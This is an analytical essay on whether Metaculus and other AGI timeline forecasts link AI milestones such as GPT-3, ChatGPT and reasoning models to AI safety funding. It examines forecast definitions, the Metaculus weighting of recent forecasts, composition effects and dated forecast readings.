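# AI timeline forecasts as a possible link between AI milestones and safety funding

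## What would it mean for forecasts to link AI milestones to safety funding?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. It has no agreed definition, and the date a forecaster gives depends a good deal on the definition they use. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events, uses a four-part test that includes robotic skills. Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers use the standard of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of such forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, finds the Metaculus test too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of the field, and too lax because a system could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

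AI timelines are forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, and sometimes add other percentiles. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters as of December 2024 gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Timelines "shorten" when forecasters move the date earlier.

AI safety funding is money for work meant to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. It comes from foundations, governments and AI companies, and what counts as safety funding is partly a matter of choice. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early attempt to total it, counted the budgets of organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. It left out related work in mainstream computer science, such as verification. By that count, spending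 rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to about $6.6 million in 2016, figures that include very rough guesses for the companies' share.

Grants also have more than one date, since funders commit money before grantees spend it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, awarded a round of safety grants in 2015. The same article assumes that the grantees spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Finding out what prompted a grant requires its commitment date, when the funder decided on or announced the money, because yearly spending totals can trail that date by a year or two.

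### Two routes from a milestone to a grant

In the forecast route, a milestone (a dated AI release or result) changes forecasts, and the changed forecasts change funding. In the familiar version, an AI system does something few people expected, AGI looks closer, safety work looks more urgent, and funders give more. For example, a grantmaker who used to expect AGI in 2055 and now expects it in 2035 has twenty fewer years in which research might prove useful, so she has a reason to give sooner. She might also cut some things, such as a scheme for training doctoral students who would finish too late to help. The usual claim is that shorter timelines raise total funding, though they need not raise every budget line.

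A rival explanation, the headline route, also starts with a milestone and ends with safety funding. The milestone makes the news, legislators hold hearings, a few wealthy people hear about AI safety for the first time, and funding follows. Nobody involved has revised an estimate of when AGI will come, and some never had one.

If dark clouds gather over a town and a shop sells all its umbrellas by noon, there are at least two possible explanations. The clouds may have led people to expect rain, and so to buy umbrellas. Or the shopkeeper may have seen the clouds and moved the umbrellas from the back room to the front door, where people bought them on impulse. In the first explanation, the expectation of rain is a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls the part of the effect that runs through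 the mediator the indirect effect, and the remainder the direct effect. Both explanations can be true on the same morning, and counting clouds and umbrellas can't separate them. That would require knowing what people expected and when, and ideally finding a day when expectations changed but the shop display stayed the same.

Put milestones for clouds, forecasts for the expectation of rain and grants for umbrellas, and the forecast route needs three things to be true:

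1. Forecasts move after milestones.
2. Funding moves after forecasts.
3. The link between forecasts and funding is not just the milestone acting directly on funding.

The first two are claims about the order of events. *Mediators of the Disparities in Depression Between Sexual Minority and Heterosexual Individuals*, a health research review, describes temporal ordering as a key assumption of mediation analysis in general, and favors studies that measure cause, mediator and outcome separately and in sequence. If safety funding changed before forecasts did, the forecasts did not cause that change.

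The list has a third item because order in time is not enough to show that forecasts link milestones to funding. For example, an AI release might shorten forecasts in December and bring in new donors in January. The two changes would be correlated, and the forecasts would have moved first, but the donors may have responded to news coverage of the release without seeing any forecasts. In that case, the release would have caused both changes separately.

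A rise in safety funding after a milestone is weak evidence on its own for either route, because a field that was already growing will tend to have more money after any milestone. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* reports that spending nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, years before GPT-3, and dates the field's fast growth from the publication of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machine intelligence.

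The forecast that matters for a grant is the funder's own, but funders seldom publish theirs at regular intervals, so outsiders also have to use public forecasts as a stand-in. A well-informed funder might revise her timelines a month before the Metaculus crowd does. Her funding would then change before the public forecast did, even though her own forecast had caused the change.

### The milestones

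The table lists nine dated events that might have moved forecasts, funding or both.

| Date | Milestone | Why it counts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 paper | New tasks from a few examples, with scale as the main change |
| 11 June 2020 | GPT-3 API | Selected outsiders could use the model |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla paper | Better results from the same computing budget |
| 4 April 2022 | PaLM announcement | Gains from scale had not levelled off |
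| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Mass public use within weeks |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | A clear jump in ability, with the public already watching |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering |
| 20 December 2024 | o3 announcement | Large gains on hard reasoning tests three months after o1-preview |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's new flagship, arriving when many timelines were already short |

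GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to continue whatever text a user supplies. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave it 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model. They tested whether it could pick up a task from the prompt alone, typically from 10 to 100 worked examples, with no further training. It often could, but it struggled on some tests of inference and reading comprehension. Participants in the discussion summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. A forecaster who accepts this can extrapolate from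 the trend instead of waiting for the next idea. The public saw less of this progress, because OpenAI (2020) launched its API, the service through which other people's software could call the model, as a private beta for approved applicants.

The two events of spring 2022 were both research results announced without a product that the public could try. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (fragments of words). It used the same computing budget as Gopher, a model four times its size, and beat both Gopher and GPT-3 across a large range of tasks. Developers could therefore get noticeably more out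 of the computers they already had. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, then reported on a Google model with 540 billion parameters whose scores on a common set of 58 tasks were still rising with size. PaLM solved 58% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with an average of 60% for children aged nine to twelve.

ChatGPT is almost the reverse case. OpenAI (2022) built it on a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022, so the launch was more a public event than a new capability. It was free and worked as a conversation. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) dates the launch to 30 November 2022 and gives 57 million users by the end of December. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported about 100 million monthly users in January, the fastest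 growth of any consumer application up to then. Both sources rely on outside estimates from the investment bank UBS.

This contrast is the most useful part of the list because it can help show whether funders respond to forecasts or to headlines. The 2022 papers gave specialists a reason to revise their forecasts when the general public had little to react to, whereas ChatGPT gave the public much more to react to than it gave specialists. Funders' decisions should therefore have changed somewhat from spring 2022 if they respond to forecasts, but only from ChatGPT's release if they respond to headlines. The two effects partly overlap, because specialists can also be surprised by how useful an older model becomes with a good interface, and 80,000 Hours thinks that ChatGPT did shorten many people's estimates.

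Exact dates matter here because small differences can reverse the order of events. In the discussion under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one commenter saw a very steep change in the forecast in early 2022. Another placed the change around December 2021 and objected that Chinchilla and PaLM would then have come too late to explain it. The GPT-3 and Chinchilla papers are dated here only to the month, so any interval counted from them could be off by up to a month.

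OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the rollout would begin with a limited set of organisations. By early October 2026 the model had been out for about five weeks, long enough for a daily forecast to change but too short for most surveys or grant rounds.

### How often each series takes a reading

Public forecasts come in three kinds, and for questions of timing the main difference between them is how often anyone takes a reading.

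Metaculus participants can change their forecasts on any day, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the scoring system rewards accuracy, which gives participants a reason to update their forecasts when there is news. Expert surveys are run a year or more apart. One-off panels and forecasts on internet forums appear irregularly.

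Reaction time is the time from a milestone to the first dated observation that shows a clear shift. When observations are sparse, it can only be given as a range. For example, if a survey is run five months before a release and again eleven months after it, and the second median is much earlier than the first, respondents could have changed their minds at any time after the release. The reaction time is then between zero and eleven months. Another survey at month four that showed no shift would narrow the range to between four and eleven months. The timing alone doesn't show that the release caused the shift.

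In the researcher surveys, for example, the median date for machines that beat humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. 80,000 Hours takes this as a sign that ChatGPT and language models surprised researchers as much as everyone else. That may well be right, but GPT-4 also came out between the two rounds, and two surveys aren't enough to separate the effects of the two releases or to show whether the forecast shifted suddenly or gradually.

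A forecast made only once cannot show whether forecasters react to AI milestones. In 2022, a panel of 33 superforecasters, people with strong records on political questions, gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048. A reply in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* gives that figure little weight, partly because the panel answered before ChatGPT and the reasoning models. The panelists may have changed their forecasts since then, but only asking them the same questions again would show this.

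### Years remaining

The number of years remaining in a forecast can also fall when nobody has changed their mind, simply because time passes. A median fixed at 2032 leaves ten years in 2022 and six in 2026. 80,000 Hours shows the Metaculus forecast falling from 50 years away to five within four years. Four years of that 45-year drop come from the passage of time and about 41 from revision, so the distinction hardly matters in this case. When the median date barely changes, however, the passage of time may account for the whole movement.

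Forecasts could also keep the breakthrough the same number of years away as time passes, which a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects technology executives of doing on purpose. An executive who said "five years" in both 2021 and 2026 would have moved the predicted date from 2026 to 2031.

Whether we use the forecast date or the years remaining matters for funding. A foundation that wants to spend its money before AGI arrives will give more each year as its forecast date approaches, even if that date never changes. On a chart of grants against years remaining, it would look as if milestones were raising funding through forecasts, even though no milestone had caused the increase. The effect of a milestone therefore has to be measured by changes in the forecast date, while years remaining is the better measure of how much time a funder thinks is left.

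## What do the Metaculus AGI questions measure?

Metaculus has two long-running questions on AGI, which forecasters answer with a probability distribution over dates. The weak question (3479), opened on 18 January 2020, is when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The strong question (5121), opened on 23 August 2020, omits the word "weakly". Each question defines its system by four tests. The median is a forecast of when one system will pass those four tests in public, and passing them may be quite different from what a funder means by AGI.

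### The weak question

The oldest wording is in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single software system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

- **Conversation.** Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
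- **Common sense.** Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", what is too big?
- **Mathematics.** Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
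- **A video game.** Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. The game rewards the player so rarely that programs learning by trial and error have little to learn from.

The system also has to be "unified", which is meant to rule out four specialist programs bundled together. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or name the objects on the screen while it plays a video game.

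The question resolves when a developer demonstrates such a system or credibly states that an existing one meets the criteria. The answer therefore depends partly on whether anyone runs the tests. A company might have a system that could pass all four but see no reason to test it on a 1980s video game. If people disagree about whether a system meets the criteria, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote.

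### The strong question

The strong question's tests are harder, and only "at least some humans" need to be able to pass them. The prediction site Manifold runs a copy of the question, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which preserves an older version of the text:

- **Conversation.** Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio files, in which the judges ask questions designed to unmask the machine.
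- **Robotics.** Put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions.
- **Knowledge.** Score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
- **Coding.** Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, counting only the first answer to each.

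The system must again be unified. A public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by a three-person committee can resolve the question.

The strong question asks for the date on which a system passes the last of these tests, which many forecasters probably expect to be the robotics one. The median on a separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022), was May 2029 at one point, several years earlier than the medians recorded for the strong question in 2025 and early 2026. None of the nine milestones is a robotics result, so a forecaster could find o1-preview very impressive and still not change her date for the strong question, because she already expects the model car test to take until 2035.

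### Changes of wording

The weak question originally had "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title. By March 2023, the date of the copy in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), the title said "weakly general AI". The change may have affected what casual visitors thought they were forecasting, but the four tests an AI would have to pass, including the limit of ten SAT exams, were the same.

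Metaculus did change the criteria of the strong question. The March 2026 version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only a 90% average on the knowledge test, without the 75% minimum on every subject. Parts of the older text must also have been added after the question opened in August 2020, because the paper on the knowledge dataset came out that September and the APPS paper in 2021.

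Metaculus strongly discourages changes to open questions, since people have already forecast on the old terms, and it usually notes any changes on the page. Dropping the 75% minimum makes the criteria slightly easier to meet, which should make the forecast date a little earlier. The effect is probably small if robotics is the bottleneck. But forecasters in 2020 and 2026 were answering slightly different questions, and comparisons of their medians should allow for that.

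### Could a system pass and still not do most jobs?

80,000 Hours thinks the Metaculus AGI questions leave out important abilities. Neither question tests whether a system can come up with new scientific ideas or pursue a project over a long period, which much paid work requires. A system could in principle hold a two-hour conversation, assemble a model car and pass the required exams, but still lose track of a three-week project.

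Defenders of the questions say the tests weren't meant to cover every ability. They argue that because the tests vary widely and a single system has to pass all of them, a system that passes could presumably do many other things. This argument is somewhat convincing for the strong question, but less so for the weak one, whose tests are narrower and don't include any physical work.

Other definitions of AGI are based on jobs, such as OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, disputed some people's claims that AGI had already arrived and asked for clearer milestones in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. A funder who worries about AI replacing researchers, for example, needs a forecast of when that will happen, and the Metaculus date could be years too early or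 too late. However, for forecasts to link milestones to funding, only the changes in the two dates need to match. If something moves the funder's own date five years earlier and the Metaculus date about five years earlier, the Metaculus series is still useful to someone studying the funder's grants.

### How Metaculus calculates the median

The exact weight that the community prediction gives to recent forecasts matters a good deal here. Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person, leaves out bots by default, and numbers the remaining forecasts from oldest to newest. If there are *N* forecasts, the oldest is number 1 and the newest is number *N*. Forecast number *n* then gets a weight proportional to

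e^√n

On a date question, the site uses these weights to combine everyone's probability distributions into one. The median is the date at which the combined distribution's cumulative probability reaches 50%.

With 354 forecasts, the newest has about seven times the weight of the 284th and more than 50 million times the weight of the first. As a rule of thumb, if a question has N forecasts, about √N people have to forecast or update before the community prediction changes substantially. For 354 forecasts, that is 19 people, and the newest 19 forecasts carry about 42% of the weight. For 1,800 forecasts, roughly the number on the strong question in early 2026, it is 42 people, and the newest 42 forecasts carry about 40%.

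Only the order of the forecasts counts, not how long ago each was made, as a Metaculus employee points out in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*. A forecast can remain among the most recent for weeks when few people are forecasting, but in a busy week dozens of newer ones may follow it.

Forum users were already citing the square-root rule in April 2022, so the weighting has probably stayed the same since at least then, though this is less certain for 2020 and 2021. In November 2024 Metaculus retired a separate forecast that gave more weight to people with good track records. It also now withdraws a forecast automatically if the forecaster hasn't renewed it after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless they choose another setting. This has very little effect on the AGI questions. The weak question is due to close in 2200, so 10% of its lifetime is 18 years.

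### When the median moves and nobody has changed their mind

In April 2022, a forum commenter found that the number of forecasters on the weak question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If the 70 newcomers made the 70 most recent forecasts, they would have about 87.5% of the total weight, despite being only a fifth of the forecasters.

To see how this affects the median, suppose the earlier forecasters all share one distribution and the newcomers all share another. The probabilities in the first two columns are invented.

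| AGI by | Earlier 284 | New 70 | Combined, equal weights | Combined, Metaculus weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 30% | 53% | 35% | 50% |
| 2040 | 45% | 68% | 50% | 65% |
| 2042 | 50% | 72% | 54% | 69% |

The median is 2042 before the newcomers arrive and 2034 afterwards, although none of the 284 earlier forecasters has changed their forecast. If every forecast counted equally, the median would have moved only to about 2040. This is a composition effect, meaning that the combined forecast changed because the group of forecasters changed.

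The real effect in April 2022 was probably smaller, because some earlier forecasters must have updated that month, making their forecasts among the newest too. If 70 of them had updated, evenly mixed in with the newcomers, the newcomers' share would have dropped to about half, which is still a lot for a fifth of the forecasters.

The median can shift even if nobody new joins and nobody changes their forecast. Metaculus' *Now you can reaffirm your predictions* introduced a button that lets people resubmit their old forecast unchanged. This doesn't affect their score, but the forecast then counts as recent and gets more weight in the median. If twenty people with short timelines press the button in the same week and nobody else does anything, the median moves earlier.

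People tend to join an AI question when AI is in the news, so changes in who is forecasting are likely to affect the median most just after a milestone. This is a problem for studying funding, because the publicity around a release could move the median earlier and bring in new donors without anyone revising a date. A study could check for this by following only the people who forecast both before and after the milestone. Their median would show whether they had revised their dates, but calculating it requires the individual forecasts as well as the published median.

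### Who forecasts, and why they bother

Most people who forecast AGI in their spare time are presumably interested in AI, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they differ from forecasters in general. Using the same definition of AGI, the 2022 panel of superforecasters placed the date by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving about two decades later than Metaculus forecasters did in December 2024, though part of that gap must come from the two years between the forecasts.

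*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives some idea of who volunteers for a different forecasting survey. It describes 421 people who made forecasts about AI, mostly recruited through a newsletter and posts on X. They had very short timelines. Nearly three quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Metaculus forecasters may be different, but they also chose to take part.

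These questions give forecasters only weak incentives to be accurate. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes scores that reward people for reporting what they really believe, but Metaculus can only award them once a question resolves. As of August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was scheduled to resolve on 24 December 2199, or earlier if AGI comes first. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 would therefore expect to wait 35 years for a score, while someone who expects it in 2028 would expect to wait about three. If this affects who takes part, it favours people with short timelines. Metaculus also displays the median forecast, so people can roughly copy it instead of making their own.

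Metaculus forecasters can't put more money on a view they're confident in, as they could in a betting market, and a guess made in ten seconds counts for as much as a week's work if both are submitted at the same time. The discussion in *Metaculus and medians* includes the complaint that a median hides the outliers who would have raised their stakes if they could. It also mentions the weak question as a case where an average would be silly. That seems right, because a few people who put some probability on the 2190s could make the average date many years later.

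### Dates that do not fit together

On 30 October 2025, the Metaculus page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed several related forecasts. The median date was October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for the strong version of the question. On another question, forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 32.8 months after weakly general AI, which would be July 2030 if counted from the October 2027 median. Taken literally, these forecasts put superintelligence almost three years before any AI system meets the strong question's criteria, which include talking to a judge for two hours and building a model car.

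Several things could explain why the three forecasts seem inconsistent. Only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for the strong AGI question. Medians also can't be added the way averages can, and the middle half of the superintelligence forecast ran from 9 to 135 months. A superintelligence might have no robot body, and so fail the car test for some time. Still, a forecaster who held all three views would need to explain how they fit together, and many people probably answer each question without looking at the others.

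Because of this, neither question gives a very reliable date for AGI. The direction in which the forecasts move is more reliable, particularly when both move together after a milestone. If only the weak AGI forecast moves, the reason might be as narrow as progress on video games.

### What newcomers and track records add

A composition effect can reflect a real change of mind. For example, a researcher who had always assumed that AGI was fifty years away might have read the PaLM announcement in April 2022, changed her mind, and joined Metaculus that weekend. The milestone shortened her timeline, but she counts as a newcomer because her old view never appeared in the data.

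There is also some evidence that newcomers make the crowd more accurate. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* tested this on past yes-or-no questions by removing the forecasters with the lowest reputation scores. The combined forecast got worse, but only slightly. New users start with a slightly negative reputation, so the filter may have removed mostly newcomers rather than bad forecasters, and those newcomers may have known something the others didn't. The author suspects that questions with a range of possible answers, such as dates, behave differently.

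The Metaculus community's record on questions that have resolved is good overall, but weaker on AI. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. According to *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, the community scored 0.127 on all yes-or-no questions but 0.210 on those about AI. A simple rule based on how often earlier questions had resolved "yes" scored about 0.25 on both. The community's forecasts on AI are therefore informative, but they beat the simple rule by only about a third as much as its forecasts on questions in general.

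Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts decades ahead. A blogger who writes as niplav studied two sets of about 45,000 forecasts each, made one day to ten years in advance, and knew of no large set of resolved forecasts made further ahead. People who are good at predicting next year's election may be no better than anyone else at predicting AGI. This matters less for the funding question, because a grantmaker can act on a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

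## How soon did the Metaculus forecasts react to GPT-3, ChatGPT and reasoning models?

The weak question's date fell most sharply in April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT. It moved earlier again after ChatGPT, but by much less. It then moved later for most of the next three years, apart from a dip around the end of 2024, and moved about a year earlier in autumn 2026.

### The dated readings

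In March 2023, LessWrong user Gabe M downloaded the strong question's history from Metaculus and posted a chart of it in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. An up-to-date export for both questions would settle most of the doubts about timing. Without one, the series has to be pieced together from forecast dates that people recorded at the time and saved copies of the Metaculus pages.

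The best sources for 2022 are two bloggers. Scott Alexander covered the weak question in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). The other blogger, who wrote *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), read that column, looked up the question's page the next day, and kept noting the date, often to the minute, until December. Hadshar, who wrote up a 2022 forecasting tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, adds readings of both questions from 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release.

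An archive can store a page long after its numbers were current, so a saved copy's storage date may be much later than its forecast. One copy of Anthony's page for the weak question, stored in September 2025, has 1,516 forecasters, but the count had already reached 1,581 by 30 December 2024. People rarely withdraw from a question, so the copy with fewer forecasters almost certainly has the older numbers. Another copy, with 1,554 forecasters, has two storage dates, 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. By the same reasoning, its numbers must be from before 30 December.

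The table puts uncertain copies in order of forecaster count. "By" means that the numbers are from that day or earlier.

| Date of reading | Weak question | Strong question | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Not yet open | About 20 (weak) | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | Opened on the 23rd | | Forum comment |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | | Forum comment |
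| Around March 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | 284 (weak) | The Decoder; count from a forum comment |
| April 2022 | 2036 | 2045 | 354 (weak) | Posts from the time |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
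| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 747 (weak) | The Decoder |
| Before 21 December 2024 | 12 November 2027 | | 1,516 (weak) | Metaculus copy |
| Before 21 December 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | 1,523 (weak) | Metaculus copy |
| Before 22 February 2025 | | 29 November 2031 | 1,421 (strong) | Metaculus copy |
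| By 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | | 1,554 (weak) | Metaculus copy |
| By 30 December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | | 1,581 (weak) | Metaculus copy |
| By 22 February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 | 1,499 (strong) | Metaculus copy |
| By 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | 1,663 (weak) | Metaculus copy |
| By 9 August 2025 | | July 2032 | 1,741 (strong) | Metaculus copy |
| By 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | | 1,674 (weak) | Metaculus copy |
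| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 1,700 and 1,800 | Metaculus copy |
| By 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 | 1,800 (strong) | Longterm Wiki |
| By 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | 1,800 (strong) | Longterm Wiki |
| By 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 1,700 and 1,900 | Metaculus copy |
| By 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | 1,800 and 1,900 | Metaculus copy |
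| By 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 1,800 and 1,900 | Metaculus copy |

### GPT-3: a reaction, or twenty people?

Only the weak question has a forecast from before GPT-3, because the strong one opened about ten weeks after OpenAI launched the API. The reaction was apparently large: the weak question's date fell about 18 years, from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2032 by August. A forum commenter also gave the date as 2032 in November, so the low probably lasted more than a week.

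But there were only about 20 forecasters at the start. Under Metaculus's current weighting, the newest five of 20 forecasts carry 54% of the weight, and the newest one carries 13%. If five people with short timelines happened to join that summer, they could have set the median by themselves.

A rough calculation shows how much the group's median could vary by chance. Suppose the forecasters' own median dates had a standard deviation of 20 years, an invented but plausible figure. Twenty forecasts with those weights are about as informative as 12 with equal weights, so the group's median would typically be off by about seven years because of who happened to take part. The medians of two separate groups of that size would typically differ by about ten years, so a fall of 18 years would be unusual but not astonishing. The crowd had probably grown by August, which would reduce the noise somewhat.

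The later rise is also hard to reconcile with a considered reaction to GPT-3. By October 2021 the weak date had gone back to 2047. In a comment under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, the researcher and blogger gwern remembered 2021 as a year in which plenty of important research supported scaling. One forum commenter wondered whether people were disappointed that there was no GPT-4 yet, which might be part of the explanation. But since the date rose 15 years during a good year for AI, GPT-3 may have had little to do with the earlier 18-year fall.

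GPT-3 may well have changed some forecasters' minds, but the weak question is poor evidence that it did. There is no reading from the weeks just before the paper, so the forecast could have started falling before May.

### April 2022

The next drop is much better documented. The weak date was around October 2042 beforehand. A forum post in early April 2022 put it at 2036, and on 18 April Alexander reported that it had fallen sharply to 2033 during the previous week. He called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history, but noted that the date had also been 2033 for a time in 2020.

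He connected the fall with the announcements of Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that makes pictures from written descriptions. But he wasn't sure they were enough to explain it. None seemed to him a bigger advance than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, and he could think of four or five equally exciting results from the previous decade. Yet in one month the forecasters had cut the time remaining from about 20 years to about ten, and another cut of that size would have left none.

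Alexander also worried that the explanation might instead be an information cascade, in which people in a small community grow more confident mainly because they see one another growing more confident. At the start of April, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had posted an essay on LessWrong in which he more or less gave up hope that humanity would survive AI. The essay contained little new about timelines, but it frightened people. Many of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus also read LessWrong, and Alexander recalled that an earlier debate there had moved a related Metaculus question by a few percent.

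The timestamps in *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* give this some support. At about 2 pm on 19 April, the day after Alexander's column, the weak date was November 2032. By 4:42 pm it was 14 June 2032, by the next morning it was 6 February 2032, and by the morning after that it was 30 January 2032. It had moved more than nine months earlier in under two days, and none of the nine milestones falls in those days. The most likely cause is that people read about the forecast and went to Metaculus to add their own. Earlier that month, sixty new forecasters had joined within a few days, so part of the April fall probably came from a change in who was forecasting.

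But by 19 June the weak date had moved another three years earlier, to 9 January 2029. If the first fall had been mostly panic, some of it would probably have reversed. In the tournament that Hadshar describes, one team wrote that Gato had surprised many observers, including the Metaculus community. Gato, a DeepMind model from May 2022, could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. A single system that does many things is close to what the weak question requires. Gato isn't among the nine milestones, but it may have moved this forecast more than some of them did.

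The date then went back by about ten weeks between 19 June and 3 July. A move of two or three months may therefore be noise, even with several hundred forecasters.

Some evidence also suggests that the decline began before any of the spring announcements. The weak date had already fallen from 2047 in October 2021 to 2042 in about March 2022, which fits the December 2021 turning point that gwern saw on the chart of the strong question. Another commenter, dsj, thought the data too noisy to pick out a month, but suggested that people were starting to notice chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The forecasts may have declined slowly over the winter and then plunged in April. The first five years of the drop, already a substantial revision, took about five months, and the next ten took a few weeks.

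### ChatGPT and GPT-4

The Decoder reported in spring 2023 that the weak date had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, but between 82% and 88% of the fall happened before its release. The comparison starts just before the April 2022 plunge, and by 31 October 2022 the weak date was already in 2028. Return's *When will a human level AI be built?* (2022), written for the magazine's autumn issue, also gave 2028.

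On 9 December, nine days after ChatGPT's launch, the weak date was 30 October 2027. It had been 21 March 2029 on 3 July, so it had been moving earlier by about 3.2 years per year. At that rate, it would have moved another 11 months earlier by late March 2023. It actually moved about 21 months, assuming The Decoder's figure is from late March. The earlier trend would therefore account for roughly half of the movement after 9 December, leaving the rest to be explained by ChatGPT and GPT-4 together.

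This comparison somewhat understates the movement after ChatGPT, because a forecast of 2028 made in late 2022 can't fall by ten years without putting AGI in the past. Measured by time remaining, the weak forecast fell by nearly three quarters between March and October 2022, from about 20 years to between five and six. It then fell by about half, to a little under three years, by the following spring. By this measure the winter's movement was also large, though smaller and less sudden than that of spring 2022.

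It is hard to tell exactly how soon the forecast reacted to ChatGPT. On 9 December 2022, the forecast date had moved no more than the earlier drift would suggest. The next dated reading, in a LessWrong post of 24 March 2023, put weak AGI a little over two years away, but GPT-4 had come out ten days before that post. The readings are consistent with either a steady revision all winter by people trying ChatGPT or a shift in the median within a week of GPT-4's release.

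One commenter under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* defended a late reaction to ChatGPT. Critics had said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 should not have surprised anyone who had followed the field for three years. The commenter replied that before the public could try these models, AI news had the same breathless tone to outsiders as cryptocurrency scams and IBM's Watson, and that they could only tell the difference by using the models. This is plausible, and it would mean that ChatGPT gave new information to people who had discounted the 2022 papers.

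The forecast for the strong question may have reacted more to ChatGPT than the one for the weak question did, though there is less data on it. Its date fell from mid-2057 in about March 2022 to 2045 in April. A team in Hadshar's tournament, writing before the end of October, gave a Metaculus AGI date of 2042 and said it had dropped by 15 years in recent months. That must be the strong question, because the weak question's date had never been near 2057. Hadshar puts the strong question's date at 2040 on 31 October, and by spring 2023 it was October 2031. The total drop was therefore about 26 years, of which about 17 came before ChatGPT and at most about nine came after it.

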